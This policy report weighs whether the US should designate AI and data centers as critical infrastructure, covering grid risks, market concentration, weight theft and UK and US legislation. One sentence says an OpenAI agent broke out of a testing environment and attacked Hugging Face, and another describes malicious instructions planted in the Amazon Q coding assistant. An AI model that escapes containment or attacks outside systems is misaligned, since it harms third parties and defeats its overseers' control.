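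Data centers can also harm the electricity grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States caused a series of brief voltage dips. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces grid reliability standards, found that about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand then dropped off almost at once. The data centers' protective equipment had switched them to backup power. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, so a sudden loss of demand can be dangerous, as can the sudden loss of a power plant. The American Security Project reports further unexpected disconnections from the eastern and Texas grids after September 2025, which led to changes in how operators model and monitor large data centers.

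Slower effects, such as data centers' growing demand for power, may matter more. In December 2025, PJM, the grid operator for Virginia, Pennsylvania and nearby states, fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of the power reserve it needs for 2027 and 2028. Data centers accounted for about 97 percent of the expected growth in demand.

These grid problems come from the size of data centers and the settings on their equipment, regardless of what the servers compute. Energy regulators can address much of this under their existing powers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already has an open proceeding on connecting very large customers to the grid. A new AI sector would add little to that, except perhaps better communication between utilities and data center companies.

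### How concentrated the industry is

An outage at one provider does more harm when few others exist. Montgomery told Congress that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 percent of the market. His figure comes from a software vendor's blog and describes cloud services, though news reports of the hearing repeated it as a share of data centers. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, puts the three companies' share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at a little over 60 percent in late 2025. Britain's competition regulator found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 percent of cloud spending there.

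Those shares do not measure dependence on AI models. To argue that such dependence is a risk, Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology about "algorithmic monoculture," in which many organizations make decisions with the same model and so can fail in the same way. The concern is reasonable, but the group does not estimate how many hospitals or banks use any one model.

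It does describe one near miss specific to AI. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run because they contained a syntax error.

Figures on AI use are easier to find than figures on dependence. The American Security Project counts more than 440 federal uses of AI as "high-impact," meaning the output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects. Some of those agencies could presumably go back to an older method for a day, though perhaps not all. The group also reports that only about 1 percent of data center capacity is available. This strengthens the case for worrying about large AI sites, because a developer that lost a very large one might have nowhere to restart its model.

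The evidence on disruption therefore supports treating large data centers and cloud providers as critical, an approach closest to Montgomery's proposal. The case for treating AI model developers as critical rests mostly on how much more the country may come to depend on them.

### Stolen model weights

Americans for Responsible Innovation also points to the risk that a foreign government or criminal group will steal model weights. Developers spend billions of dollars to produce them, and a thief could use them to build competing products or carry out attacks. The group cites researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, who in 2024 identified 38 distinct ways someone might try to steal weights.

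Theft of model weights is a serious security problem, but it doesn't fit well with a law about "incapacity or destruction," because the developer's own model keeps working. If a spy uses stolen weights to break into a water utility, the country may well suffer debilitating harm, but that harm would come from the loss of the water system, which is already critical infrastructure.

Supporters could reply that a developer might shut its model down after a theft, for example to check whether the intruder had also altered it. Tampering would fit the law better than copying does, because a hospital that cannot trust a model's answers effectively cannot use it. But this argument is about disruption, so it needs evidence of dependence on AI models, which is still missing.

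Theft of model weights is a poor reason to create an AI sector, but an SRMA could still work on it once the sector exists. The legal definition limits what counts as critical infrastructure, but an SRMA helps its sector with security risks more generally. If the government created an AI sector because outages would be so harmful, the SRMA could also help developers guard their weights.

### Gaps in the present rules

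CISA's third criterion is whether existing rules and institutions already manage the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation says they do not, and compares AI with two industries that the Biden administration considered but did not make sectors in 2024. It argues that space already had regulators and that the risks of the bioeconomy resembled those of other sectors, while AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual dangers such as corrupted training data.

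The comparison with space is weaker than the group suggests. The group itself says officials rejected a space sector because space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that separating it made no sense. People who would leave AI with the existing sectors make the same argument about AI. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, goes further and regards AI as a product of critical infrastructure.

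Federal security rules for data centers have gaps. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone who works in an AI data center. The federal program FedRAMP sets security requirements for cloud services that government agencies use, but a private hospital or pipeline company that rents the same kind of service gets no such guarantee. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that data center owners, many of them large technology companies, have mostly set their own security requirements.

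Data center owners have strong reasons to protect equipment worth billions of dollars. They have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, such as patients whose hospital loses its records. That gives the government a reason to act, mostly by writing rules, but designation alone would not give it the authority to write them.

### What coordination could add

The last criterion is whether the industry would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation says AI companies cannot defend themselves alone against foreign governments, because each company can protect only its own systems. A lead agency could share intelligence with them and connect them with the sectors that use their products.

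Some of this already happens without a new sector. Algeier's ISAC has members from cloud computing, data centers and AI, and they share threat intelligence. Algeier told Bloomberg Government that the data center members also deal regularly with the FBI's office in Northern Virginia. In April 2026 the White House science office told federal agencies to share information with AI companies about foreign "distillation" campaigns, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one.

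Neither the companies nor the government seems to have a map of who depends on what. A hospital may buy scheduling software without knowing which model the vendor uses, which cloud runs the model, or which substation powers the data center. No company in that chain can see all of it, and some would rather not share what they know with the others. A lead agency could probably help most here, and the American Security Project's call for mandatory mapping of data centers' water and power supplies is the most practical idea in any of the proposals.

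But the shutdown had already halted CISA's own study of these dependencies. Montgomery told Congress that the department had proposed cutting CISA's budget for working with outside partners by 65 percent, and he cited press reports that the division responsible had lost as many as 95 percent of its staff. If CISA led the new sector, it would need to rebuild that staff to finish the map. Americans for Responsible Innovation might avoid the problem by choosing another agency, but it has not named one, so nobody can judge whether that agency would have enough staff.

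## What a designation would change, and where the two sides part

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the country depends on large data centers. Supporters and opponents of a new sector disagree about whether AI is distinct enough to need one, whether the label would protect anything without new law, which agency could do the work, and whether other measures would do more.

### Is AI distinct enough?

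A similar argument arose over cloud computing in 2023, when the Biden administration was preparing to replace PPD-21. In *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won't Enhance Security*, Yinuo Geng of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, opposed making cloud computing a critical infrastructure sector.

Geng thought the sector's boundaries would be too hard to draw. One cloud company rents out bare servers, another sells tools for building software on them, and a third sells finished programs. Some computing is also moving out of large data centers and onto equipment closer to users, so any list of who belongs in the sector would soon be out of date.

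Geng also doubted that designation would add much protection. Competition already pushes providers to recover quickly from outages, and many data leaks happen because customers set up their storage incorrectly. If a hospital leaves patient files open to the internet, a council of cloud companies can't do much about it. Geng preferred to give the existing sectors training, clearer contracts with providers, and guidance that fits each industry.

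The argument about boundaries applies at least as well to AI, since the broadest proposal covers everything from chip factories to chatbots. Later events have weakened the argument about protection. Geng wrote that people tended to worry more about how customers use the cloud than about the providers' own security. But the October 2025 Amazon outage began in Amazon's own software, and better customer settings would not have stopped Iran's drones.

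The Biden administration used the boundary argument against designating space when it issued NSM-22 in April 2024, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024). The administration planned to reconsider space later. Officials do not seem to have explained publicly why they passed over the bioeconomy, which covers industries that make products from living organisms. Americans for Responsible Innovation says they did so because its risks resembled those of existing sectors.

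In the 2021 review, which CISA prepared, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) saw "an opportunity to designate" both industries but recommended only that officials evaluate each one, and look for a lead agency only if the evaluation showed a need. CISA had not yet put either industry through its own test. Supporters of a space sector often say the White House ignored CISA's advice. The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack* states that CISA recommended the sector in 2021, and Montgomery told Congress much the same, but this overstates the recommendation.

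A candidate needs a yes to all five of that test's questions, which Americans for Responsible Innovation condenses into four criteria. The last question is whether the "key stakeholders" need a partnership beyond those they already have, so the companies' own views count as evidence. No data center operator testified at the April hearing. The department also warned that the United States already had far more sectors than the average country in a 2018 international survey, and that too many sectors could fragment the work.

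AI looks more like space than Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges. Many industries use both, and existing sectors already cover parts of both. AI differs from the bioeconomy in that a fault in one widely used model could affect banks, hospitals and utilities on the same day. A GPS failure could also affect many industries at once, because farms, power grids and financial markets rely on it. Montgomery says space needs its own sector because so many industries depend on it. Anyone who accepts his reasoning for AI should probably accept it for space too.

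A smaller step would be to make data centers a subsector of information technology, which would avoid having to define the whole AI industry. The Secretary of Homeland Security could probably do this without a new presidential directive, as the Secretary did in January 2017 when making election infrastructure a subsector of government facilities. The government has no agreed definition of a subsector, however, so the benefit would depend on how CISA used the designation.

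A formal evaluation could settle much of this. The Homeland Security Act requires an assessment of the sectors at least every five years, and the next is due about now. CISA would need to finish its interrupted study of how other industries depend on data centers and extend it to AI models. The case for designating AI would be strong if many hospitals and banks could not work for a day without one of a few models. If most could switch to another model or an older method, the existing sectors would probably be enough.

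### Would the label protect anything without new law?

The United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside water, energy and emergency services. In *Data centres*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, the UK government acknowledged that there were "currently no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience."

The factsheet describes how two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed during a heat wave in July 2022, taking down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals. The failure cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. The designation came later, and it did not require any operator to install better cooling.

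The government is now filling the gap with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It covers data centers whose computing equipment has a power supply of at least 1 megawatt in normal operation, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs. The American Security Project's threshold is 100 megawatts, which would leave out much of the British industry. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts the country's total capacity at about 2,000 megawatts.

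Size is a rough measure of importance, as the minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged in February in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). He said the bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller data centers that serve essential services. This is a workable way to decide which buildings count, but it would not help classify an AI developer that rents all its computing.

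Under the bill, operators above the thresholds would have to:

- take "appropriate and proportionate" steps to manage security risks and keep their services running
- register with Ofcom, the communications regulator
- report significant incidents, including some near misses, within 24 hours and in more detail within 72
- tell customers whom an incident has probably harmed

Ofcom could inspect sites, interview staff and impose fines, including daily fines for continuing breaches. The bill exempts data centers that the intelligence agencies run and those that handle secret government data.

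The UK's cyber bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Ministers must then write detailed regulations, and MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the duties will start in stages. compliancehub.wiki (2026), a website for compliance staff, expects little practical effect until around 2028. By then, British data centers will have been critical infrastructure for about four years without binding security requirements of this kind.

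Singapore has put its requirements into licenses. Lee (2026) reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that parliament passed a law in October that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers to have a license. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore.

Supporters of designation can reply that Britain's designation came before its law and may have made the law easier to pass. That is possible, but the order of events does not prove it. Legislation could also take longer in the United States, since Congress let even the existing chemical security program lapse. Ofcom's first inspections should provide better evidence. If they show that most operators raised their standards after September 2024 but before the new duties applied, designation alone will look more useful than it does now.

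### Who would lead?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's recommendations leave open which agency would be the SRMA for AI, but CyberScoop reports that the group wants CISA to lead on cyber threats. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, said there were other options but CISA made the most sense because it already works across departments and has experience with other sectors. This plan, like the American Security Project's, depends heavily on what CISA can do.

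The Commerce and Treasury Departments are the most likely rivals, since both have taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump. Commerce includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the government's AI standards center. In 1998 President Clinton made it the lead agency for information and communications, a job that later passed to the Department of Homeland Security. The Treasury set up Gold Eagle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed an industry-run safety body for AI developers, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to the law firm King & Spalding's note *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

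Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects a fight over jurisdiction. He thinks the government will eventually treat at least frontier models as critical infrastructure, though perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology.

In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security suggested choosing among qualified agencies based on their technical expertise, whether industry trusts them to protect the information companies share, and their resources. Commerce is probably strongest on expertise, but it also enforces export controls on AI chips, so companies might hesitate to share information with it. The Treasury knows how banks use AI but has less experience with data centers. CISA knows the work of a lead agency best but has the most obvious shortage of resources.

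Montgomery told Congress in April that 40 percent of posts in CISA's key mission areas were vacant, by the agency's assessment. The president's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut another $707 million and leave CISA with just over $2 billion. The administration has since begun to rebuild the staff. MeriTalk reports that CISA started a push in June to hire 329 people, and that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin later told lawmakers the agency planned to recruit about 600 over the next year.

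CISA is also behind on its plans. The latest final national infrastructure plan dates from 2013. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security promised a new one for 2025, but it had not appeared by the time of Montgomery's testimony. CISA's task force with communications and information technology companies on supply chain risks expired in January 2026. In 2021 federal auditors urged CISA to assess whether its help to the communications sector was effective, but it had not done so by April. Data centers already fall partly under that sector, so this record is a fair guide to what their owners can expect from CISA.

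Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, believes the government will eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. But he told CyberScoop that the government shouldn't simply add a seventeenth sector and tell it to work like the others, because the existing sixteen "are all over the place" in how they function. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that policymakers "trade substance for ceremony" if CISA loses capacity while data centers become more important.

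Adding a sector might lead Congress to give CISA more money, but designation itself provides none. Montgomery wants Congress to require CISA to assess whether its staff and structure are adequate for its legal duties. Congress already ordered such an assessment in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, but the Biden administration never completed it. Until CISA completes one, nobody can say with much confidence whether it could take on another sector without neglecting the nine it has.

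### Would other measures do the job better?

The case for a designation depends on whether the aim is to protect AI companies from attack or to protect the public from their models. Suppose a developer has excellent security and no outages, but its model helps a criminal break into a water utility. Better protection for the developer would not have prevented the break-in.

NIST's draft guidance on AI data centers, Special Publication 800-239, is mainly about protecting the companies. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft covers threats such as corrupted training data, dishonest employees and attackers who intercept traffic between data centers that are training a model together. It recommends checking users and machines continuously, even after they log in, monitoring the gateway through which requests reach a model,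 and having a person approve important steps such as putting a model into service.

These measures could make model weights harder to steal. They would not protect against a drone attack or a cooling failure, because the draft leaves out buildings, power, cooling and personnel, which NIST plans to cover separately. The comment period on the draft closed on September 25. The guidance is voluntary, but Wiley Rein notes that agencies have written earlier NIST standards into federal contracts, so this one could become binding on companies that sell to the government, whether or not AI is designated a critical infrastructure sector.

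Naming individual companies would avoid most of the difficulty of defining a sector's boundaries. CISA could put a major cloud provider on its list of systemically important entities without deciding whether a chip factory belongs to the AI industry. The list's predecessor held about 500 organizations in 2024, according to Nextgov. However, listing a company has the same weakness as designating a sector, because it mostly brings attention and help. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security recommended studying whether its Secretary should be able to require security measures from the owners of the most important infrastructure. Congress would have to grant that power, which would make a list of companies much stronger than a new sector without it.

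According to King & Spalding, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced two bills in July 2026 that would create binding duties. One of them, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054), would require data centers that need 25 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use, backup generators and stored fuel. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports annually, and companies that knowingly failed to report could face fines of up to $100,000 a day. The bill would also generally deny a tax break to AI data centers without a green-building certificate.

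The reports would provide some of the missing information about what data centers depend on. But the bill would not require any data center to become more secure, and details of a site's backup power could help someone planning an attack. A law written for security would probably let CISA collect that information and keep it confidential.

Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. A developer that withheld access could face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The agency would test the model and send the developer advice on security threats. It could not block the release, even if it had not finished the tests, and the developer could ignore the advice. Under Trump's June executive order, developers can choose whether to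 give the government early access.

The bill would give the government an earlier look at dangerous capabilities, but it would also create another copy of the weights for spies to target. That look might still come too late for some incidents. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a testing environment, and a rule that applies 21 days before release may not cover a model that is still in testing.

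King & Spalding considers the bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. Parts of the bills could plausibly pass in a later defense bill, since Congress used the fiscal 2021 defense act to write the lead agencies' duties into law.

British ministers are trying to add oversight of AI models to the bill that protects data centers. They proposed an amendment on October 19 to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Members of the House of Lords have asked for more, including an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems,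 according to a September report, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

| Measure | Protection for AI companies and data centers | Protection for the public from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Designation as a sector | Advice, warnings and coordination | Indirect, if it helps prevent theft of weights |
| NIST draft guidance | Voluntary safeguards for computing systems | Indirect, for the same reason |
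| Systemically important entity list | Priority for federal help | Little |
| S.5054 (data center disclosure) | Information about power and water needs | None |
| S.5061 (access to frontier models) | Little | Mandatory access for testing, with no power to stop a release |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Help with finding and fixing software flaws | Voluntary testing before release |
| UK data center duties | Binding security requirements | None |
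| UK amendment on AI incidents | Little | Inspection and testing, on Smith's reading |

One agency might struggle both to protect AI systems and to restrict dangerous ones. The Department of Homeland Security describes the ideal lead agency as one whose mission fits keeping its sector "secure, resilient, and operational." Such an agency would be an awkward choice to order a dangerous model offline, and developers might tell it less about their weaknesses if it had that power.

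The Department of Homeland Security is the lead agency for protecting the nuclear sector, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and sets binding safety rules. Congress could divide the work for AI in a similar way, but it would first have to create or choose the regulator. If a president designated an AI sector before Congress did so, the public might assume that the lead agency was making the models safe, when its main job would be to help protect the companies that build and run them.
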